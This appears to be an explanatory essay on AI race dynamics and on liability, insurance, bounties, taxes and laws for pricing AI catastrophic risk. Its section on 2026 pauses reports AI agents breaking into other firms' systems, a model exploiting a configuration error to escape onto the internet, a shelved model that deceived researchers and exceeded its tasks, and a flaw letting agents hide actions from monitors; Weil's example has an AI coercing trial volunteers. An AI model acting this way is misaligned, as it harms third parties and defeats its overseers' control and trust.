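Tan also considers a firm that believes it is more careful than its rival. In the example, suppose it thinks its own system would be 90 percent safe and its rival's only 85 percent. Beating the rival then reduces its expected loss by $35 billion, which more than covers the $10 billion cost. It would deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing, and a worse catastrophe would strengthen its incentive to do so. Tan counts the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among those who have justified racing this way. The reasoning is valid if the firm really is safer, but this can't be true of both rivals.

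Tan doubts that a smaller AI disaster would frighten everyone into cooperating, as many people expect. It might convince the players that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but the severity of a catastrophe doesn't affect their decision. Players who believed they were safer than their rivals would speed up. He thinks a disaster would slow the race only if it were bad enough to lead to new rules, such as a deposit that a firm forfeits if it deploys an uncertified system, or an agreement to share the winnings. If the second player got a quarter of AGI's value, for instance, the $11 billion threshold would double.

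But a near miss can also change people's estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, which affects Tan's threshold. If it lowered the players' confidence in the system from 90 to 50 percent, AGI would have to be worth $20 billion, instead of $11 billion, before they preferred to go first. If the value of AGI were rising quickly, the higher threshold would probably delay them only briefly.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

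In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does, but both do worse if both defect than if neither does. The ten-firm race fits this description. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that the wider race is also a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that people overestimate the gains from racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

A more direct objection is that nobody should want to win if winning is likely to kill them. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes this argument with two players who can each build AGI or pause. If both pause, nothing happens. If only one builds, that player either wins the prize or causes a catastrophe that kills both. If death is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone is worse than pausing once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10 percent. If death is 99 times as bad, the threshold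 is 1 percent.

Above that limit the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side wants to pause if the other pauses and to build if the other builds, much as in the four-firm race. An agreement to pause wouldn't need punishments, because neither side would gain by breaking it if the other kept to it. Each would only need to be confident that the other was doing so. Tan describes a similar finding from a model by the think tank RAND, in which mutual restraint is stable when the risk from an uncontrolled AGI outweighs the advantage of being first.

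Tan replies that these models describe players who have not yet started racing, while his players assume their rival will continue. The disagreement is largely about whether a rival would stop too, and whether anyone could tell if it had.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models those questions. Two firms keep advancing their technology until each decides to stop for good. A firm that stops keeps earning money from what it has already built, although a rival that continues may take some of its business. The danger comes from developing the technology and ends only when both firms have stopped. A firm continues whatever its rival does when the risk is low, but when the risk is high it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

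If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the race always ends before the danger passes a certain level. A firm can stop at that point knowing that its rival will notice and stop too. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop loses business while the danger continues, so each prefers that the other stop first. If they are slow enough to find out, both may race until there is a disaster. Even when both firms are rational, the same thing happens if each thinks it too likely that the other will never stop.

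Even perfect monitoring protects bystanders poorly. Coordination can stop firms from destroying themselves through rivalry, but it doesn't make them take other people's deaths into account. Suppose another year of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 20 percent if its rival stood still. The two firms may then keep going until the risk of disaster reaches about 20 percent a year, because in this model they stand to lose only their own future profits.

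### What the firms did in 2026

The heads of two leading laboratories have described a situation much like a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh note that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

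Anthropic had promised to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate. It weakened that commitment in a new version of its policy, which took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change cost Anthropic nothing and freed it from a promise that might have become expensive. It fits both race models, since a firm with a long lead loses little by pausing, while a firm without one may fall behind.

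OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work during the summer, after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The best-known target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. In this type of training, a model attempts tasks and developers reward good results. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both firms lost research time but kept selling their existing models.

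OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company halted training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, and set teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted systems. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found some, and OpenAI fixed the flaws and restricted internet access before restarting on 1 October.

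OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. A rival relying on that statement would have learned of the restart three weeks after it happened, a delay twice as long as the pause itself. Outsiders also can't easily check the quality of the safety work done during a pause. Earlier in the year, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but they had not verified the fixes.

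OpenAI's largest commercial sacrifice was probably GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI shelved it in late September and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers got their upgrade two and a half to seven weeks late. As a rough comparison, the firm in the worked example would lose about $400 million of its $3 billion profit if it sold nothing for seven weeks. But OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only what the better model would have added.

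The delay protected OpenAI's customers as well as the public. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the shelved model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. A business doesn't want software that acts without permission and misreports its work. The training pauses were also partly self-interested, because an agent that breaks into another company can bring lawsuits and new regulation.

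AI firms have given up less by calling for a joint slowdown. In September, Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed outside evaluators inside the laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed about pacing and promised to match that commitment. Two months later, OpenAI released its new model two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and claimed that the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

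These calls may be sincere and still serve the firms' interests. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy that firms may support industry-wide rules because shared limits reduce the pressure to give up safety for speed. DuPont and the DNA suppliers had a similar reason to want their competitors regulated.

The pauses are evidence against the most extreme version of Tan's model, in which coming second means losing everything. A firm that believed this would hesitate to stop for even 11 days near the end of the race. OpenAI stopped, and in November it was still raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Its leaders may think that AGI is too far off for a few weeks to matter, or that the second firm will still do well. Either belief would make short delays acceptable, but gives little indication of what a firm would do if a delay might lose it the lead for good.

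Tan's doubts about small disasters have stronger support. The July attack and the September escape led to pauses and repairs, but the firms then went back to building stronger models. Because nobody died in either incident, neither shows what effect a much worse accident would have.

A clearer test would be a firm withholding a model that works well for its customers and endangers only other people, while a rival sells something similar. None of the 2026 pauses quite fits. The nearest case is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense over surveillance and weapons, in which it risked losing a large customer to protect people who weren't its customers. But Anthropic was refusing particular uses of the model, which it kept selling to everyone else.

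## Damages, bonds and bounties: making AI firms pay before a catastrophe

Nobody can sue after human extinction, so any scheme to make an AI firm pay for that risk has to collect the money beforehand. The firm might pay after a smaller accident, before it deploys a model, or when an informer proves that the firm has built something forbidden. In each case, somebody has to decide how much to charge for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

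### Damages for a near miss

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, set out the best-known proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). (Tort law covers most lawsuits over injuries, apart from broken contracts.) In one of his examples, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky new drug can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and some of them fall ill. The company that deployed the system couldn't have been sure the harm would be so limited. Weil wants juries to make the company pay punitive damages for the worse outcomes it risked, on top of compensating the patients for their losses.

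In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each victim's share, which in simpler notation is

*S* = *N* × (*c* / *C*) × (*e* / *E*)

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for any court to compensate, *c* is this victim's loss, and *C* is the total loss the company should have expected from accidents small enough to compensate.

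Suppose the system carries the one-in-a-million chance of extinction from the worked example, so *N* is $82 billion. There is also a 10 percent chance of a near miss in which 200 patients lose $500,000 each, or $100 million in total, so *C* is $10 million. If we ignore *e* and *E* for now, each patient gets $4.1 billion. The company pays $820 billion after a near miss and nothing otherwise, so on average it pays $82 billion, the same as the expected harm. If the chance of a near miss is only 0.1 percent, the damages after one have to be $82 trillion.

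This works only if *C* is the loss the company should have expected beforehand. Weil also suggests that a jury could estimate *C* from the harm the system actually did. In the example, that would raise *C* to $100 million and cut the damages to $82 billion. The average payment would then be $8.2 billion, a tenth of the expected harm.

The last part of the formula makes damages larger in cases that reveal more about the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halved this victim's expected injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, *e* is 1. If they would reduce that risk by only 10 percent, *e* is 0.2. *E* is the average *e* across all the smaller harms. Patients whom the system deceived would therefore collect much more than customers who lost files to an ordinary software bug, and a company couldn't escape the damages just by fixing bugs.

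The jury would also have to estimate *N*. Weil wants it to use the risk a reasonable person would have expected when the company trained or deployed the system, without raising the figure because an accident later happened. Evaluators such as METR could help by listing ways the system might cause a catastrophe and testing whether it could and would do each one. Their total risk estimate would be a minimum, since they might miss some ways.

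In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said that juries needn't be accurate as long as they don't err systematically in one direction. That would be true only if companies could pay any award. Raising an award beyond what a company can pay doesn't increase the payment, while setting one too low reduces it, so even unbiased errors would lower the average payment.

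The economist Robin Hanson earlier proposed a fixed formula for damages, partly to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Damages would grow with the number of dangerous features from a checklist that were present in the accident. If each feature multiplied the damages by ten, three features would multiply them by 1,000. Weil finds the formula arbitrary and points out that many items on the checklist, such as whether a system improved itself, are matters of degree.

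Weil's *N* can include future people. Counting 42 billion expected future lives at $10 million each raises *N* from $82 billion to about $502 billion, and raises the damages at a 10 percent chance of a near miss to about $5 trillion. Future people can't collect their share, and most of the money would go to the 200 patients. Weil suggests paying some of it into a fund for AI safety, which would be the nearest thing to a payment to later generations.

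### Who could pay the damages

Damages of more than a company owns give it no further reason to be careful, as with the reactor owner. Weil therefore wants governments to require AI companies to carry insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. A regulator would decide how much harm a model could do, and the company could deploy the model only if it could find insurance it could afford. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he adds that this would restrain executives who underrate the danger or don't expect a near miss, because they would have to convince a more cautious insurer.

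But there isn't enough insurance. Weil's paper assumed companies could insure up to $1 trillion, but he told AXRP that policies tend to stop at about $10 billion. The table shows what the company and its insurer would pay on average if that were all the money available.

| Chance of a near miss | Damages needed | Average payment with $10 billion available | Average payment with $1 trillion available |
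|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $820 billion | $1 billion | $82 billion |
| 1% | $8.2 trillion | $100 million | $10 billion |
| 0.1% | $82 trillion | $10 million | $1 billion |

The firm in the worked example makes $3 billion, so it would carry on in all three cases with $10 billion of cover. If near misses were rare enough, it would carry on even with $1 trillion of cover.

A company could also gain by preventing near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil's formula is meant to stop this by raising damages as near misses become rarer, but damages can't exceed what the company and its insurer can pay. He accepts that his scheme works poorly for catastrophes that happen without smaller accidents first. The scheme would also give companies a strong reason to hide a near miss, because admitting one could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

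Trout (2024) proposes something closer to the nuclear system in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. Developers would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that caused or easily could have caused catastrophic losses, and would have to insure that liability. He expects insurers to model the risks, monitor developers and lobby for stricter rules. The limit makes the liability easier to insure, but it also means developers wouldn't pay for the expected harm of extinction.

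*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects to Weil's scheme because it may be hard to find smaller harms that reliably accompany the uninsurable ones, and because damages awarded after an accident are a poor guide to which risks a company should reduce. It proposes instead that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge each company according to its risk. For extinction, the government's promise to pay would be as worthless as a private insurer's, but no competitors would undercut it, so it could keep charging the full $82 billion, and the premium would in effect be a tax.

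US law makes near-miss damages difficult too. Weil argues in Noema that courts should apply strict liability to frontier AI, as they do to blasting with dynamite or keeping wild animals. He thinks judges could do this under existing doctrine but probably won't by default. Punitive damages would need a bigger change, because they normally require malice or recklessness. The Supreme Court has also said that few awards of ten or more times the actual damages are likely to be constitutional, and $820 billion is 8,200 times the patients' loss. California, where several leading AI companies are based, doesn't let insurers pay a policyholder's punitive damages.

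Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes. With a statute, companies would also know what to expect before the first accident, whereas courts can only decide cases as they arise.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so accidents that might count as near misses do happen. But a jury applying Weil's rule would have had to decide what chance of extinction OpenAI should have expected from those agents. In a commentary for LawAI, Weil replies to this kind of objection that other ways of governing AI also depend on estimates of catastrophic risk.

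### A deposit before deployment

Tan, whose race model has two players competing to deploy AGI first, would collect the money in advance. Whoever wanted to deploy would first place a large sum with an independent custodian, or raise it by selling a catastrophe bond, whose buyers lose their money if a specified event occurs. With a deposit *B*, a player prefers to go first only if AGI is worth more than

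(*I* + (1 − *π*)*B*) / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*)

As before, *I* is the cost of deploying, *π* is the chance that the system is safe, and *S* is the second player's share. In the earlier example, deployment cost $10 billion, the system was 90 percent likely to be safe, and the second player got nothing. A $100 billion deposit would double the threshold from about $11 billion to about $22 billion.

Tan finds that the deposit should be at least twice each player's loss from a catastrophe, because a planner would count both players' losses. Here that means $1.4 trillion, which raises the threshold to $167 billion. He admits that nobody could post enough to cover the end of the world, but argues that any deposit helps. He counts only the players' losses, and including those of everyone alive would raise the deposit to $82 quadrillion.

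In the formula, a player loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe. But under the rule Tan describes, a player loses it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. He chose this rule because nobody could enforce a penalty after extinction. It also allows a much smaller deposit, since a certain loss of $140 billion deters a player as much as a 10 percent chance of losing $1.4 trillion. For the product in the worked example, the deposit would fall from $82 quadrillion to $82 billion.

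The certifier then matters more than the deposit. A certified firm pays nothing for the risk that remains, and an uncertified firm loses the same amount whether its system is slightly or extremely dangerous. The scheme is therefore equivalent to a licence with a very large fine for operating without one, unless the certifier estimates the risk and sets the deposit accordingly.

Tan would return the money once the firm has deployed AGI safely, but gives no date for that. Grace expects many AI catastrophes to come decades after the decisions that led to them, so a deposit returned after a year would be gone before most of the danger had passed. Waiting longer wouldn't show that the system was safe either. If the chance of disaster was one in a million, we would expect ten years to pass without one, and we would learn very little about whether the true chance was higher or lower.

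An authority could return the deposit in stages, as evidence accumulated that particular dangers had passed. For example, it might release part when the firm withdrew a model from use, though stolen copies could still be running. The deposit would be expensive even if the firm eventually got all of it back. If the firm could earn six percentage points more by investing the money elsewhere, an $82 billion deposit would cost it $4.9 billion a year, more than the $3 billion profit in the worked example.

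Even a large deposit might not deter a player who expects to lose everything by coming second, so Tan would combine the deposit with a promise to share the winnings. Without any deposit, the second player in the example would have to receive about 47 percent of AGI's value to raise the threshold to the planner's level.

A regulator could set a higher deposit to account for future people, but those people would receive nothing if the firm got its money back. Tan doesn't say who would receive a forfeited deposit. The government could spend it on reducing the risk, which would at least help future people.

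### Paying people for the risk they bear

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares has argued that a company that risks everyone's life should pay everyone for that risk while they are still alive. He calls this "apocalypse insurance", although ordinary insurance pays after a disaster. In the worked example, the company would owe every living person $10. This is the only one of the proposals that would pay everyone who bears the risk.

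Soares meant the $10 example to illustrate a principle and didn't work out a policy. A real scheme would need a rule on whether people could refuse the $10. If they could, a single holdout could stop the product, as in Coasean bargaining. If they couldn't, a government or court would have to set the price, and $10 would be generous for someone in a low-income country but too little for many rich people.

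Another objection is that a company might pay with promises of future wealth. Suppose an AI company says its technology has a 10 percent chance of creating $1,000 trillion of wealth. It could offer humanity an extra 0.1 percent of that wealth. By the company's own figures, this offer is worth $100 billion today, more than the $82 billion it would need to cover. The company would spend nothing now and carry on as before.

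Giving up part of the winnings would be a real cost to owners who believed the company's forecast and expected to keep the promise. But the most optimistic company would find the promise easiest to make, and an optimistic company may also underestimate the danger. Requiring cash would help, because the company would have to sell the promised share to investors who could lose money by overvaluing it. An established company might be able to raise the cash, since $82 billion would be less than 5 percent of Anthropic's market value on its first day of trading.

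A charge for the risk alone could also stop a product that people would welcome. If an AI system had a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone but would otherwise greatly extend people's lives, the firm would owe $10,000 per person, or $82 trillion in total. Many people might accept the risk without payment because they expected to gain from the technology. A fair charge would subtract such benefits, at least where people hadn't already paid for them, but the benefits may be as hard to estimate as the risk.

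Soares's payments go only to people alive now. On a total view, which also counts the future lives that extinction would prevent, a company that compensated every living person in full would still pay for only part of the expected harm.

### Fines that informers collect

In *The Goal*, the website Extinction Bounties proposes using private informers to enforce a ban on dangerous AI research. Anyone who developed prohibited AI would face a huge fine, and the first person to expose the violation would receive all of it. Laboratories would have to insure against the fines, which would give insurers a reason to inspect the laboratories. Every employee would also know that a colleague could become rich by reporting the project.

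Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* starts from Hanson's rule that the fine equals the expected harm divided by the chance of detection. If every violation is caught, the fine for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is $82 billion, as in the worked example, and the fine for a one-in-1,000 chance is $82 trillion. If informers catch only half of all violations, the fines double to $164 billion and $164 trillion.

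The site accepts that nobody could pay such fines and argues that much smaller ones would be enough, because AI researchers have many other careers open to them and few would stay in a job that exposed them to a $1 million fine. If a rich backer offered to pay, informers could file a new claim for each day of work. At $1 million per person per day, a laboratory with 225 staff would owe about $82 billion in a year. The smaller fines would therefore add up to as much as the formula charges, provided that informers had evidence for every day and somebody could pay.

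This argument is convincing for workers with good alternatives, but less so for those who think they are saving the world from a more careless rival. The fine is meant to end the research, not set a price for doing it, so lawmakers wouldn't need to know whether the risk was one in a million or one in 1,000. They would still have to decide what to ban, which would be difficult. Extinction Bounties suggests leaving the details a little vague, with existing models probably allowed and more powerful ones probably banned. But when an informer can collect millions of dollars, a vague rule invites false accusations and costly disputes.

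Insurance would be of little use to a laboratory that openly broke the ban, because an insurer that expected to pay the fine every day would charge at least the full amount. It would be more useful to laboratories doing permitted work, whose insurers would want to make sure they didn't stray into anything prohibited.

The Extinction Bounties site acknowledges that its figures leave out future generations. A legislature could raise the fine to account for them, but the informer would still get the money. That doesn't weaken deterrence, since a $1 million fine costs a researcher the same whoever receives it, though bystanders and future people benefit only if the fine prevents the danger.

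### What insurers and lawmakers have done

Insurers have begun to limit what they might owe for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) distinguishes affirmative coverage, exclusions and silent exposures, such as a policy that doesn't mention AI but may still require the insurer to pay for losses it causes. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for almost any claim involving AI, for several kinds of business policy. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026.

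Some insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover AI risks. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that pay when an AI tool performs badly, such as when a chatbot gives customers wrong information. These policies mainly protect businesses that use AI. In October 2025 the press reported that OpenAI itself had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, enough for 30 deaths at $10 million a life, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount of cover was much lower.

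In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu expect insuring the results of AI work to become a valuable business, because checks on that work will be scarce and expensive. That would make more cover available for ordinary mistakes, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) rules out any commercial insurer covering extinction. Anthropic has told investors that even a survivable catastrophe might exceed the whole insurance industry's capacity.

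An article in Lawfare proposes "shared residual liability" for frontier AI firms. Like the second layer of nuclear cover, this would make more money available to pay damages than a single company has. It would also give each firm a reason to object to a rival's recklessness. But because its rivals would share the bill, each firm would have less to lose from being reckless itself.

Lawmakers have concentrated on making it easier to sue over harm that has already happened. California passed a law in October 2025 that prevents developers and users of AI from arguing in court that the system acted on its own. A Rhode Island bill went further and would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using their models, but it stalled in committee in 2025. Of two bills introduced in the US Senate that year, one would let people sue AI developers under product liability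 law, while the other would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed enough about their models.

In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on AI liability because it saw no prospect of agreement. A separate EU directive treats software as a product, so people injured by a defective AI system will be able to claim compensation without proving negligence. This directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

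Weil still promotes his broader scheme and regularly advises lawmakers, according to the notice for a talk he gave at Harvard College (2026) in February. None of these laws and bills adopts the scheme's central idea. They might help the patients in the clinical trial recover their $100 million, but they wouldn't require a jury to add damages for the risk of extinction that the company had created.

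## Taxes, licences and AI laws: what governments can correct

A government can tax a dangerous technology, limit its use, require a licence or ban it without waiting for an accident or finding an insurer. Which of these works best depends on whether the harm can be undone and how well officials can estimate its probability.

### A tax or a limit

A tax sets the price of a risk and lets firms and customers decide how much of it to create, while a limit sets the amount and lets the price adjust. If officials misjudge how much people want the product, a tax leads to more or less risk than they intended, whereas a limit holds the risk at the intended amount but costs more or less than they expected.

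Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 50 million copies of an AI system are harmless, but more would bring a serious danger of catastrophe. Officials expect a tax of $20 a copy to deter half of the 100 million customers. If customers value the system more than officials thought, 90 million may pay the tax. If the government had issued 50 million permits instead, the permits would have become more expensive, but the number of copies would have stayed at 50 million.

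The economist Martin Weitzman worked out in 1974 when a tax is better than a limit, and vice versa. According to the summary of his result in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), limits are better when the cost of producing one more unit hardly rises with output, because a small error in setting the tax then causes a large error in the amount produced. Software fits this description, since an extra copy is cheap to supply.

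Officials also need less information to ban a product than to tax it. In the worked example, if they counted only people alive today, they would only have to judge whether the chance of extinction was above one in 16 million. To set a tax, they would have to choose an amount, and the two estimates of the probability imply taxes of $8.20 and $820 a sale. But a ban gives the firm no reason to make the product safer unless officials are willing to reconsider it.

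### Adopting a technology slowly

A government can also delay a technology until people know more about it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster. A disaster would harm the industries that have switched, and some of them couldn't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming, so waiting has value.

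Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which a new technology has a 20 percent chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average and does one to five times as much harm in an industry as the technology produces there. Half of the industries that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year. They found that the best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

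Firms switch sooner because they bear only part of the harm. In one version of the model, a firm's use of the technology would cause harm worth four times the firm's output, but the firm would bear only half of that harm. The table shows the share of industries using the technology, calculated from the model's equations.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | 2.6% growth: best | 2.6% growth: firms' choice | 3.8% growth: best | 3.8% growth: firms' choice |
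|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 92% | 14% | 37% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 100% | 30% | 97% |

A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. The harm it can do grows with its power. And when future output grows almost as fast as people discount it, a few years' delay loses far less than an irreversible disaster would.

A tax could correct firms' choices, but it would have to differ between industries. For a firm that bears half of the harm it would cause, the right tax on the slower-growing technology starts at about 71 percent of what the firm could produce with it and falls to about 19 percent after 30 years without a disaster. A uniform tax would delay adoption but couldn't change which industries adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable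 for social media companies.

They therefore also consider banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen, while letting other industries choose whether to use it. They prove that some ban of this kind is always better than no regulation, and find that adding a tax is better still. Officials would need to know roughly which uses are the most harmful, but not the exact harm from each.

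The model suits disinformation or cyberattacks better than extinction. In the model, an industry that holds back from adopting the technology escapes the harm, but waiting wouldn't protect hospitals if one laboratory's system killed everyone. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how few industries use the technology. If some dangers appear only in use, people learn less by waiting. Guerreiro and colleagues cite work by Joshua Gans in which learning from use can justify faster adoption, as long as people can reverse it.

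### When the developer is more optimistic than the regulator

Suppose a regulator thinks a product has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, while its developer thinks the chance is one in 10,000. The product would otherwise produce a $5 billion gain. If the government taxes only harm that actually happens, the developer expects to pay $1 billion and releases the product. The regulator expects $10 billion of harm and would rather block the release. Guerreiro and colleagues show that such a tax works when both sides hold the same beliefs but fails when the developer is more optimistic.

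An upfront tax of $10 billion, based on the regulator's estimate, would stop the immediate release. But the developer can also test the product on a limited number of users and decide later whether to release it to everyone. An optimistic developer expects the trial to go well, so it values the trial more and wants a larger one. Under one plausible setting of the formula, a developer that expects to gain twice as much from the trial runs it on up to four times as many people.

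To correct this with a tax, the regulator would have to know what the developer believes. The developer might lie, because pretending to be pessimistic would lower its tax.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend approval in two stages. The regulator first either allows full release or requires a trial of limited size, then uses the trial results to decide whether the product may go on sale. Approval no longer depends on the developer's private beliefs. More than 50 financial regulators already let firms test products on a limited number of customers under supervision. In April 2026, Anthropic voluntarily did something similar by restricting access to its Claude Mythos model.

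The recommendation has changed since the first version of the research. In 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues concluded that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough alone, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best result. In both versions, they judge the outcome by society's beliefs rather than the developer's, so two-stage approval can block a good product if the developer is right about the risk.

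Trials also lose their value when a release can't be reversed. In the model, the regulator then can't use the results in a later decision, so it should either allow the product for everyone or forbid it. A government would face a similar choice with an AI system that could escape its developer's control during the trial.

### Who would do the inspecting

The reliability of a licence or an approval depends on the people who check the AI system. Governments could license private inspectors and require every AI company to hire one. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how the government should pay these inspectors.

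An inspector paid for each unsafe company it catches can lose money by investing in good tests. Such tests are expensive, and companies can see how much effort an inspector makes. If it invests, they behave safely, so it catches nobody and earns nothing. It then cuts its spending, and the companies become careless again. The informers that Extinction Bounties proposes to reward have less of this problem, because an employee learns about a violation at work without first paying for a testing laboratory.

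Bova and colleagues propose paying inspectors unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. A good inspector then earns money even when every company is safe. But the government still needs its own experts to discover what the inspectors missed, and it can't withhold payment after a mistake that kills everyone.

### A tax on chips

Jones estimated how much people alive today should spend to reduce AI risk. At the end of his paper, he raises but does not answer the question of whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, to fund safety research.

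If companies spent $400 billion a year on these chips and bought the same number after a 10 percent tax, the tax would raise $40 billion a year. That is about an eighth of the $310 billion that Jones gave as a minimum for the United States, but about 30 times the rough upper limit on Anthropic's annual spending on computing for safety research.

A chip tax is a crude Pigouvian tax. A weather forecaster would pay the same amount per chip as a laboratory training a dangerous model, and the laboratory wouldn't pay less if it used more of its chips for safety. The tax would slow all AI work a little, and most of its value would come from how the government spent the revenue. Its one advantage in a race is that every rival that buys chips in the country would pay it.

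Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, think AI taxes could also pay for the expertise that regulators lack. They point out that the US Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority, while a minority in the Senate can hold up most other laws. The proposals they describe mostly address problems other than catastrophic risk. Virginia's lawmakers approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax, based on AI companies' stock, to start a public wealth fund. Neither tax depends on how likely a company's models are to cause a catastrophe.

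### What the AI laws require

The main laws on advanced AI don't charge for that risk either. They require some precautions and a good deal of disclosure.

| Law or agreement | What it requires of the leading developers | Largest penalty | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Precautions |
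| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | Disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat violation | Disclosure |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None, because it is voluntary | Promised precautions |

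The EU's 3 percent maximum fine applies to companies that make general-purpose models. The maximum is 7 percent for practices that the Act bans outright, such as certain kinds of manipulation.

A fine of 3 percent of turnover is far smaller than the expected harm in the worked example. If the firm's 100 million customers paid $100 each, its turnover would be $10 billion and the largest fine would be $300 million, a tenth of its profit. The firm would need a turnover of about $2.7 trillion for the fine to reach $82 billion. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion.

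A fine smaller than the harm can still deter firms from skipping a precaution if it makes skipping the precaution more expensive than taking it. Suppose a safety test costs $100 million and the regulator catches half the firms that don't do it. A $300 million fine then costs a firm that skips the test $150 million on average, so the firm does the test. A $1 million fine costs it $500,000 on average, which might persuade it to publish a document but not to pay for the test. Bad publicity adds to the cost, and a firm can be fined for several violations.

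These laws can therefore make firms take precautions that officials have thought of and can check. Like the owner of a licensed reactor, a firm that obeys them pays nothing for the remaining danger. The maximum penalties do not rise with the number of people at risk. California's law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, and its $1 million limit applies whether a violation concerns a risk of 50 deaths or of eight billion.

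### What cost-benefit analysis for living citizens would justify

Governments could do much more without giving any weight to future people. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports far more spending on prevention, because so many living people could die.

Shulman and Thornley start with Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: a 10 percent existential risk from AI, a 3 percent existential risk from engineered pandemics, and a 5 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 percent, which leaves a 17 percent risk of catastrophe. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85 percent a decade. They assume that such a catastrophe kills at least five billion of nine billion people, so the average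 American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Jones estimates that removing that risk would be worth about $100,000 to each American. Even a programme that cut the chance of a catastrophe this decade from 1.85 to 1.75 percent would be worth about $1.8 trillion to the United States.

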